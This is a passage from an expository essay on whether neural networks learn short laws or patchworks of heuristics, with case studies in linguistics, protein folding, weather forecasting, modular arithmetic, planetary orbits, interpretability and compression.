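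Norvig also tested an argument Chomsky made in 1957 against statistical models that predict each word from the few before it. Chomsky pointed out that English speakers had never met either "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" or the same words in reverse, yet only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books from 1800 to 1954, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times the probability of the other.

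Modern language models have gone far beyond this and write fluent, grammatical text in many languages. Their designers supply a vocabulary of word pieces, an architecture that lets each piece influence predictions of later ones, and a huge amount of text, but no grammar. In the 2023 preprint *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi concluded that their success undermines nearly every strong claim that language is innate. He considers the models genuine theories of language because they represent the structure and meaning of sentences. In the published version (Piantadosi, 2024), he also answers the objection that such models can't explain why languages are as they are.

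Whether a language model counts as a theory depends on what a theory has to do. It assigns probabilities to sentences, as a scientific theory might, but it isn't a domain theory, because its account of grammar isn't explicit. Piantadosi's argument is strongest as a reply to the claim that no learner could acquire grammar from text without innate rules, and it shows much less about how children learn grammar.

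Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that humans learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less data than language models do. If a child hears 10 million words a year, they will have heard 100 million by age ten. Chinchilla's training text was about 14,000 times as long. A learner with the right inborn bias could need far fewer examples, so Chomsky could still be right about children even if networks learn language without that bias. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, think that the models learn real linguistic structure and should change how linguists think, but reject the idea that decades of work on that structure were a mistake.

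### Languages that no one could speak

Chomsky and others have also claimed that language models would learn a language impossible for humans just as easily as a real one. If so, the models would have no bias that suits human language in particular. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by rewriting English text according to unnatural rules. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence at random, and others used rules that depended on counting word positions, which linguists often consider impossible in a human language. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on each version and found that it struggled more with the impossible languages than with ordinary English.

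The interpretation depends on how the text was rewritten. Randomly shuffling a sentence of ten different words adds log₂(10!), or about 22, bits that no learner can predict, so every learner would do worse on such text, whatever its bias. Reversing each sentence adds no randomness because anyone can undo it, so an ideal predictor would need about the same total number of bits for the reversed text as for the original. If a network still does worse on reversed text, the likely cause is its own inductive bias or a detail such as how the text was split into tokens.

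A small replication, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), included this case. GPT-2 small reached an average loss of 0.83 on natural text, 1.81 on reversed text and 1.63 on text with an artificial negation rule. The researchers had expected no difference. They trained only one network on each version, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that GPT-2 learned several of Kallini and colleagues' impossible languages almost as easily as English, and argues that the difficult ones were simply more complex or random. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites Hunter's objection that the Kallini study has no comparison with languages whose rules depend on phrases. Without that comparison,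 a network's trouble with a counting rule might only show that any extra rule is hard for it to learn.

The main doubt is whether the result holds outside English. *Anything Goes?* (2025), a study of several language families, found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, though the difference shrank for some versions that shuffled only nearby words. But real languages as a group were not easier to learn than impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) is more negative, reporting that GPT-2 often did better on the impossible version and that results for each real language resembled those for its own altered versions. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the probabilities that trained multilingual models give to test sentences.

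The experiments therefore refute the claim that language models learn all languages equally easily, but nobody has found a boundary in the networks that matches the one linguists draw between languages humans can and cannot learn. GPT-2 seems to have a modest preference for some properties of natural word order, which may be enough when the training text is very large. This preference came from the architecture and training method, not from a theory of grammar, though the models relied on text written by people who already knew the language.

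### Proteins: known physics and an infeasible search

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In experiments that won the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids can be enough to determine the shape, and he proposed that the chain settles where its free energy is lowest. A short procedure could then predict the shape by computing the free energy of every possible shape and picking the lowest. But if each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, there would be 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Checking a trillion a second would take more than 10^28 years. Unlike the pseudorandom boxes, this search must have a shortcut, because many proteins fold in less than a second.

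In 2020, DeepMind entered its network AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, about two-thirds of the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold trained on the many thousands of structures that biologists had measured over half a century. For each new protein, it received an alignment of related sequences from other organisms besides the protein's own sequence. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other, so an alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. Biologists had worked out this principle long before AlphaFold. John Jumper and his colleagues reported that accuracy dropped substantially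 when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences. The designers also built in some geometry, such as treating each amino acid's backbone as a rigid unit.

Later systems relied less on this help. Meta's ESMFold (2022) replaced the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences, and was faster but less accurate. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of the built-in geometry and extended prediction to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

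James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov asked in 2022 whether AlphaFold 2 had learned something like the energy function. They withheld the alignment and gave the network a sequence and a candidate structure, which was sometimes close to the real one and sometimes far from it. The network's confidence in its output ranked the candidates by quality at least as well as the best existing methods. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network has an approximate energy function but usually needs the evolutionary data in the alignment to find the right region to search.

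In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested four newer models, including AlphaFold 3, on predicting how proteins bind small molecules. In one test they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells, and changed all the amino acids lining the binding pocket to glycine. Glycine is the smallest amino acid, so this removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but the models still put ATP in the pocket. When the researchers changed the same amino acids to phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, the predictions still tended towards ATP's original position, and in some of them atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible.

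Both results can be right, since they concern different models and different tasks. Roney and Ovchinnikov's candidates were alternative shapes for sequences that exist in nature or resemble them, whereas no evolutionary process would produce a pocket made only of phenylalanine. A function learned from natural proteins could rank their shapes well and still be wrong about an artificial one. But the same physics applies to both, so if the model in the ATP test had learned a general energy function, it should have moved the ATP once there was no longer a physical reason for it to be there. Its predictions seem to rest partly on recognising familiar protein families, which works well as long as new proteins resemble old ones.

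### Weather: forecasts without the equations

Weather, like orbits, can be described by a short theory, in this case the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics. Supercomputers solve these equations approximately on a grid, starting from the latest observations. Forecasts are sometimes wrong because the observations have gaps, the grid is too coarse for small clouds and gusts, and small errors grow.

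Learned models train on past states of the atmosphere to predict the next state, typically 6 or 12 hours ahead, without solving the equations. They then use each prediction as the input for the next. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. In a paper in *Nature* that August, the company compared it with leading models on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent were as good as the earlier models' two-day forecasts.

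DeepMind's model also did well in live use. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, through 6 September 2026, it predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It predicted storm strength only about as well as they did. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), Lowry reports that the physics-based European and American systems predicted Hurricane Isaias's landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead. This is only one storm, and the physics-based systems did unusually badly on it.

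Specialist forecasters still correct the models' output by deciding which models to trust and how to blend them. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says in the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

These successes fit the view that a large model can predict accurately without relying on a short theory, even where one exists. But forecasting may need less detail than meteorologists assumed. DeepMind's model uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, which the company describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models use. Nobody fully understands why this is enough to forecast a hurricane's strength.

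### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A network fitted to past storms may fail on storms outside their range, whereas an equation for the wind in a storm applies at any strength. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. Storms are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so they removed every training example with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This took out roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point scale of hurricane strength. As a control, they trained other networks after removing the same number of examples at random but keeping the strong storms.

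They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hPa. The control networks forecast these storms fairly well but tended to underestimate their strength. The networks trained without strong tropical storms predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When they started from a storm whose pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, they forecast that it would weaken. They predicted everyday weather and the storms' paths as well as the controls did, so a forecaster could not have detected the problem from their ordinary performance.

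Removing strong storms from only one ocean reduced forecast accuracy much less. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms, for example, could still forecast some of them, apparently by using what they had learned from Atlantic storms. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressures were just as low, because different processes drive them.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 seems to be a similar case. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 60 millimetres in 12 hours, averaged over the area, when the training data for Dubai contained nothing above 33. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Their training data included equally heavy rain from similar weather systems elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found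 evidence that the models had drawn on those events, and no evidence that they had extrapolated from lighter rain. Retraining the models without the distant storms was too expensive, so the evidence is less direct than in the hurricane experiment.

Sun and colleagues also checked the hurricane forecasts against a law of physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

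g dZ/dr = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre, with f = 0.00005 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second requires Z to rise by about 5 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 70 metres per second requires it to rise by about 10. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the networks had trained on all the storms. Those networks therefore forecast the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well, although their forecasts violated one of the main physical laws of such storms.

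Newer models may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's FGN, the design behind its current weather models, with the European physics-based system on 41 cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted the path better for about 90 percent of them. It underestimated the strongest winds, but its stronger winds still matched lower pressures almost as consistently as in the reference data (a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88). Its training had scored each quantity separately and never rewarded this relationship. Ranking is a weaker test than the balance equation, though, because a model can rank storms correctly while getting every wind speed wrong.

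Rare events remain the main weakness of learned weather models. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which physics-based models beat learned ones on record-breaking extremes. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few typhoons that turned suddenly. These findings agree with Hasson and colleagues' account of direct fit. The hurricane results also show that the range within which a model can be trusted depends more on the type of storm than on where it occurs.

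Learned weather models also depend on physical equations, even though they can forecast a hurricane without solving them. Most of these models train on ERA5, a record of the world's weather since the mid-twentieth century that couldn't have been produced without equations. Weather stations and satellites never measured the whole atmosphere at once, so the European forecasting centre filled the gaps by running a physics-based model over the past and adjusting it to fit the observations. The gradient-wind balance holds in ERA5 because the physics-based model enforces it. The networks may have picked up the record's errors too. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms resembled ERA5's in strength even after further training on data with stronger winds, although they don't claim to have shown that ERA5 is the cause.

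## Whether networks find a simple law when one exists

FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones fairly well even though its forecasts broke a basic law of cyclone winds, so a network can predict accurately without having learned the law behind its data. This is easier to study with addition or a planet's orbit around a star than with weather, because the whole rule fits on one line and researchers can look for it inside the network. A small network trained only on addition with remainders found a compact procedure, but language models do ordinary arithmetic with thousands of partial rules. A network that predicted orbits almost perfectly showed no sign of Newton's law of gravitation, though later networks with different inputs did.

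### Addition with remainders

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 13, the remainder after dividing 126 by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The network had about 227,000 weights, so it could easily memorise the training pairs.

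The network's training accuracy soon reached 100 percent, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds a and b:

1. It turns each number into positions on a circle. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
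2. It combines the two numbers' angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. It adds up the five cosines for each c and picks the answer with the highest total.

A full turn around the circle returns to the same point, so taking the remainder requires no separate step. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6.

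This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the scores the network gives to possible answers. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, but deleting everything else cut the network's loss by 70 percent. The procedure is therefore what produces the right answers, and the rest of the network's activity slightly interferes with it.

The researchers also traced when the procedure appeared by deleting the five frequencies at different stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually came to rely more on the trigonometric procedure, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only over the next few thousand passes, as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution.

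Weight decay, the regulariser that pulls weights towards zero, seems to drive this change. Once a network fits its training data, the training error puts little pressure on the weights to change, but weight decay still favours any solution that gives the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another regulariser, the networks never generalised. Description length may explain why the networks end up with the procedure. A list of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits and grows with every new example, while the procedure stays the same length. Weight decay penalises squared weights instead of bits, but both penalties appear to favour the procedure here.

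*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of networks, credits Varma and colleagues with testing this account in 2023. If memorising becomes more efficient as the data shrink, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising when it trains further on a small enough dataset. Near the size at which memorising and generalising are equally efficient, it should generalise only partly. Both predictions proved correct. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, training and test error fell together, with no delay before the network generalised.

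*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls the change a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The procedure is more compact than a table of answers, but the network still stores separate coordinates for each of the 113 numbers and can't add with a modulus of 114. The rule also doesn't determine which procedure a network learns. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers trained on modular addition use either the procedure above, which researchers call the Clock, or another called the Pizza.

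### Arithmetic in language models

Language models see arithmetic only as a small part of a vast amount of text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four of them solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" without special training. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, a small set of components accounted for 96 percent of performance. Within these, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get the answers right. (A neuron here is one of a layer's hidden units.)

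The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern, which they call a heuristic. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain interval.

A few heuristics together can pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Only 158 gets support from all three.

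Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching neurons off. When they removed every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems that fitted the type, and by less on problems that didn't. The drop was limited because other heuristics still supported the right answer. They then chose neurons separately for each problem. Removing those whose patterns matched the problem's numbers reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

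The Clock procedure also combines partial clues, since each frequency barely separates the right answer from its nearest rival. But one formula generates all five clues, and each clue applies to every pair of numbers. The language models' heuristics have no common formula, and a neuron often fails to respond to some of the problems that fit its pattern, so Llama 3 8B makes mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. The model had the relevant neurons even for problems it got wrong, but together they pushed the correct answer slightly less than they did on problems it got right.

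Nikankin and colleagues also did not see one method replace another during training, as happens in grokking. Heuristics already produced most of Pythia's correct answers at the earliest stage when it could do arithmetic well, and the final set of heuristics formed gradually.

Later work has found more order in these models. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three language models, including Pythia-6.9B, represent numbers as points on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, because a neuron that responds to every tenth number follows a wave with a period of ten. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered evidence of such waves and thought they were only part of the mechanism.

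The form of the input may also matter. The four models read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so they can't easily add digit by digit. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Quirke and Barez on transformers that learned to add multi-digit numbers by splitting the task into parallel calculations for each digit.

### Planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from repeating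 the planet's last position.

To find out what the network had learned, they designed an *inductive-bias probe*, which tests how a trained network generalizes from a small amount of new data. Suppose two records of past positions look different but end with the same planet in the same place, moving at the same velocity around the same star. A learner that uses Newtonian mechanics would treat these as the same situation, so when it learns a new quantity from a few examples, it should assign both records the same value.

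The researchers made up 100 such quantities, each a weighted sum of the masses, relative positions and velocities that make up the Newtonian state. For each quantity, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other orbits. They compared these predictions with those of a learner that received the true state. The network often predicted similar values for very different states and different values for very similar ones.

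They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between a star of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁m₂/r².

The network received the correct forces at 1 percent of the points on our own planets' orbits and predicted the remaining forces badly. A simple method that copied from the nearest known states did well with the same 1 percent. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When the program was run on predictions from the simple method, which had access to the true states, it found Newton's law all five times.

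Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because the five samples were random draws from the same pool of predictions. The formulas could differ just because no short formula fits the predictions well. No learner could work out a planet's mass from positions alone, because the mass hardly affects the orbit. To keep the test fair, the researchers supplied two correct forces for every test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a wrong formula.

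The network may have failed to learn about forces because predicting the orbits didn't require them. The simulated planets did not pull on each other, so each one followed an ellipse. Johannes Kepler described such orbits decades before Newton, and an astronomer who knew only Kepler's laws could have predicted every position in the data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) pursued this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first found a fault in the inputs. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those of distant ones. After training, the best linear prediction of position from the token representations had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't calculate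 distances, let alone an inverse-square law. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of intervals meant that the network needed a little more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from step to step, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the new networks predicted better than ones that used tokens.

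Which law they learned depended on how far back they could see. With the previous 100 positions available, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions available, the results were reversed, and the force had an R² of 0.999. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian forecast over a short interval Δt, because

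r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's previous motion, and the last adds the star's pull. Two positions are usually too few to determine an ellipse.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but the researchers made the task easier by giving every star in their data the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied, so a network would have needed at least a third position to infer how strongly the star pulls. Someone also had to know that two positions were the right number, which is a small piece of domain theory. And a network may not use a quantity that researchers can read from its activity, which is why Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how networks learn new tasks.

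The networks that could see more past positions predicted more accurately. Kepler's ellipse is also a short rule, and it works better than calculating forces step by step for continuing an undisturbed orbit from noisy positions. Even a learner with a strong simplicity bias could reasonably settle on the ellipse. Newton's law is better for other questions, such as what happens when a third body passes close by, but the training data included no such cases.

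### What decides between a rule and a patchwork

More data can make memorising less efficient than learning a rule, as it did in modular addition, but the network won't necessarily learn the rule people have in mind. Training on twenty billion tokens about orbits didn't produce a law of force. Data can only rule out solutions that predict badly, and several different solutions may predict equally well, as Breiman's many equations did.

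Vafa and colleagues found a clear example in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Networks trained on records of games almost always proposed legal moves. Networks then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded the networks for distinguishing between positions only when the difference affected the next move.

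Regularisation isn't enough either. Weight decay was necessary for grokking in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, but Vafa and colleagues' orbit network was trained with it too. Weight decay favours a rule only if the rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives. In modular addition, the main alternative was to memorise thousands of unrelated answers, whereas for orbits it was another good way of continuing a curve.

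The pressure to be compact is probably weaker still for arithmetic in a large language model. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a result of no more than 1,000. A table of their answers would take 5 million bits, while Llama 3 8B's weights take 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. A model this size can learn thousands of heuristics, especially if each starts to reduce error as soon as it forms. This is a conjecture, because Nikankin and colleagues didn't vary this pressure, and they say it is unclear whether regularisation would help.

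Liu and colleagues' change to the orbit task instead removed the information that the ellipse depends on, by hiding all but the last two positions. Designing a task so that rival rules predict badly seems to be the more reliable way to get a network to learn a particular rule, but it requires knowing something about that rule beforehand.

### Readable neurons and long explanations

A network without a short law could still consist of parts that people can understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Researchers had widely believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job. Related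 uses often develop from that job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to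 the fact.

But a full explanation can be enormous even if every part of it is clear. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. From the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million weights, to the largest, with 27 billion, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group found the same pattern in three other model families, though the increase was smaller.

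These counts don't rule out a shorter description, because many neurons might follow one formula. Whether neurons share such a pattern matters more for understanding a network than whether each one has a clear role. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons were each close to a simple trigonometric expression in a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with those expressions left accuracy unchanged, so one page of mathematics describes most of the network. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B are just as easy to understand individually, but nobody has found a formula that generates them all.

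### Laws that a model can state

A language model can write down a rule that it doesn't follow internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human-written text, separately from learning to add.

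Vafa and colleagues saw a similar gap in three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three could recite Newton's law. The researchers gave them a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of those times, then asked them to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied as well as use it.

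Models can also state laws that nobody has written before. In 2026, for example, AI systems produced new mathematical proofs. A theorem can fit on one line, and it is equally true whether the model that proved it works by compact laws or by a patchwork of heuristics. People and proof-checking programs can verify the proof without looking inside the model. Similarly, a model that adds by heuristics can write a one-line program that adds exactly.

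## How much large models compress, memorise and gain from data

Llama 3 8B adds using heuristics that take up far more room than the rule for addition, and it has space for them because it has so many weights. The room a network needs for what it has learned is a rough measure of how complicated the domain is, at least for that network. Researchers have estimated this room by using networks to compress data and by counting the bits a network can memorise. How quickly errors fall as training data grow is a less direct clue.

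### Turning a predictor into a compressor

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and *arithmetic coding* turns those probabilities into a compressed file. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the actual first token has a probability of 1/2 and its share runs from 0 to 0.5. The sender then divides that share among the possible second tokens. If the second token has a probability of 1/4, its share might run from 0.25 to 0.375. Every number whose binary digits begin 0.010 lies in that range, so the three digits 010 are enough to identify both tokens. A receiver with the same model recovers the tokens by making the same divisions and checking which shares contain the number.

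Three bits is also −log₂(1/2 × 1/4). For a text of any length, the file is at most about two bits longer than the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, whereas a code with a separate codeword for each token could waste up to a bit on each one. Apart from the choice of units, that sum is the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model, so they are also training a compressor.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did use language models this way. They compressed the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, with and without counting the model's own weights at two bytes each:

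| Compressor | Size, % of original | Size with the weights, % of original |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla's 8.3 percent may be better than it would achieve on unseen text, since its training text included Wikipedia. Large models do badly in the last column because one gigabyte is a very small dataset for weights that take up 140. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on each gigabyte of text, so the extra savings would equal the size of its weights after roughly 950 gigabytes. Its training text was about 5,600 gigabytes, at about four bytes per token. If all of that compressed as well as Wikipedia, the compressed text and the weights together would take up about 11 percent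 of the original size. By the standard of minimum description length, Chinchilla is therefore a good model of its training set, even though it is a terrible model of a single gigabyte.

Chinchilla also compressed data unlike most of what it had trained on. Not counting its weights, it reduced small greyscale pieces of photographs to 48 percent of their size and recorded speech to 21 percent. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3 percent. The transformer with 3.2 million weights, which had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the photographs, so the ability doesn't come from the architecture alone. Delétang and colleagues attribute it to Chinchilla picking up patterns in each sample as it processes it, even though each sample is only 2,048 bytes long.

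### Coding without sending the weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, looked for a code whose length wouldn't be dominated by the network's weights. They imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the CIFAR-10 training photographs, but only the sender has the labels. Without compression, the 50,000 labels take 166,000 bits to send. Sending a trained network first would take far more, because an accurate one takes more than 428 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and the best published methods for compressing such networks still left more than 14 million.

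A *prequential code* transmits labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program, and the sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed, at 3.3 bits each. Both then train on those labels and get identical networks, so the sender can encode the next block using the network's predictions. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none are left. The receiver can then train the final network from the labels.

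With this code, the CIFAR-10 labels took 45,300 bits, or about 0.9 per label, and the final network classified 93.3 percent of test photographs correctly. The MNIST labels took 4,100 bits, down from 199,000. Random labels would have taken the full 3.3 bits each throughout, because the labels already sent don't help predict the next ones. A network can't compress random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it can memorise 50,000 of them.

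The length of a prequential code is the number of bits the final network would need plus the extra bits used while the network was still learning. On a graph of loss against examples, the extra is the area between the curve and its final level. Marty and colleagues use this area as the description length of the network. If the final CIFAR-10 network needed 0.3 bits per label (an invented figure), 15,000 of the 45,300 bits would come from labels that stay hard to predict, and about 30,000 would measure what the network learned. Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the code contains a description of the network. In October 2026 Yang and colleagues proved a version of this, in which the number of extra bits is an upper limit on the length of the trained weights.

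The theorem measures that length in a code fitted to the training procedure, so the architecture and the training program add almost nothing to the length, however much knowledge of photographs their designers put into them.

### Guarantees from compressed networks

The Occam bound requires a description of the trained network in a code fixed beforehand. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained one for image networks by training only a few thousand numbers, which a fixed random table converted into changes to millions of weights. A short seed is enough to regenerate the table, so only the few thousand numbers need describing, and the researchers rounded those to a handful of values. For CIFAR-10, the resulting ceiling on test error was about 58 percent, compared with 90 percent for guessing. It dropped to about 17 percent when they used part of the training data to choose a starting network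 and described only the later changes. The 17 percent figure is weaker evidence of simplicity, because the starting network can be arbitrarily complicated and the rest of the data then serve much like a test set.

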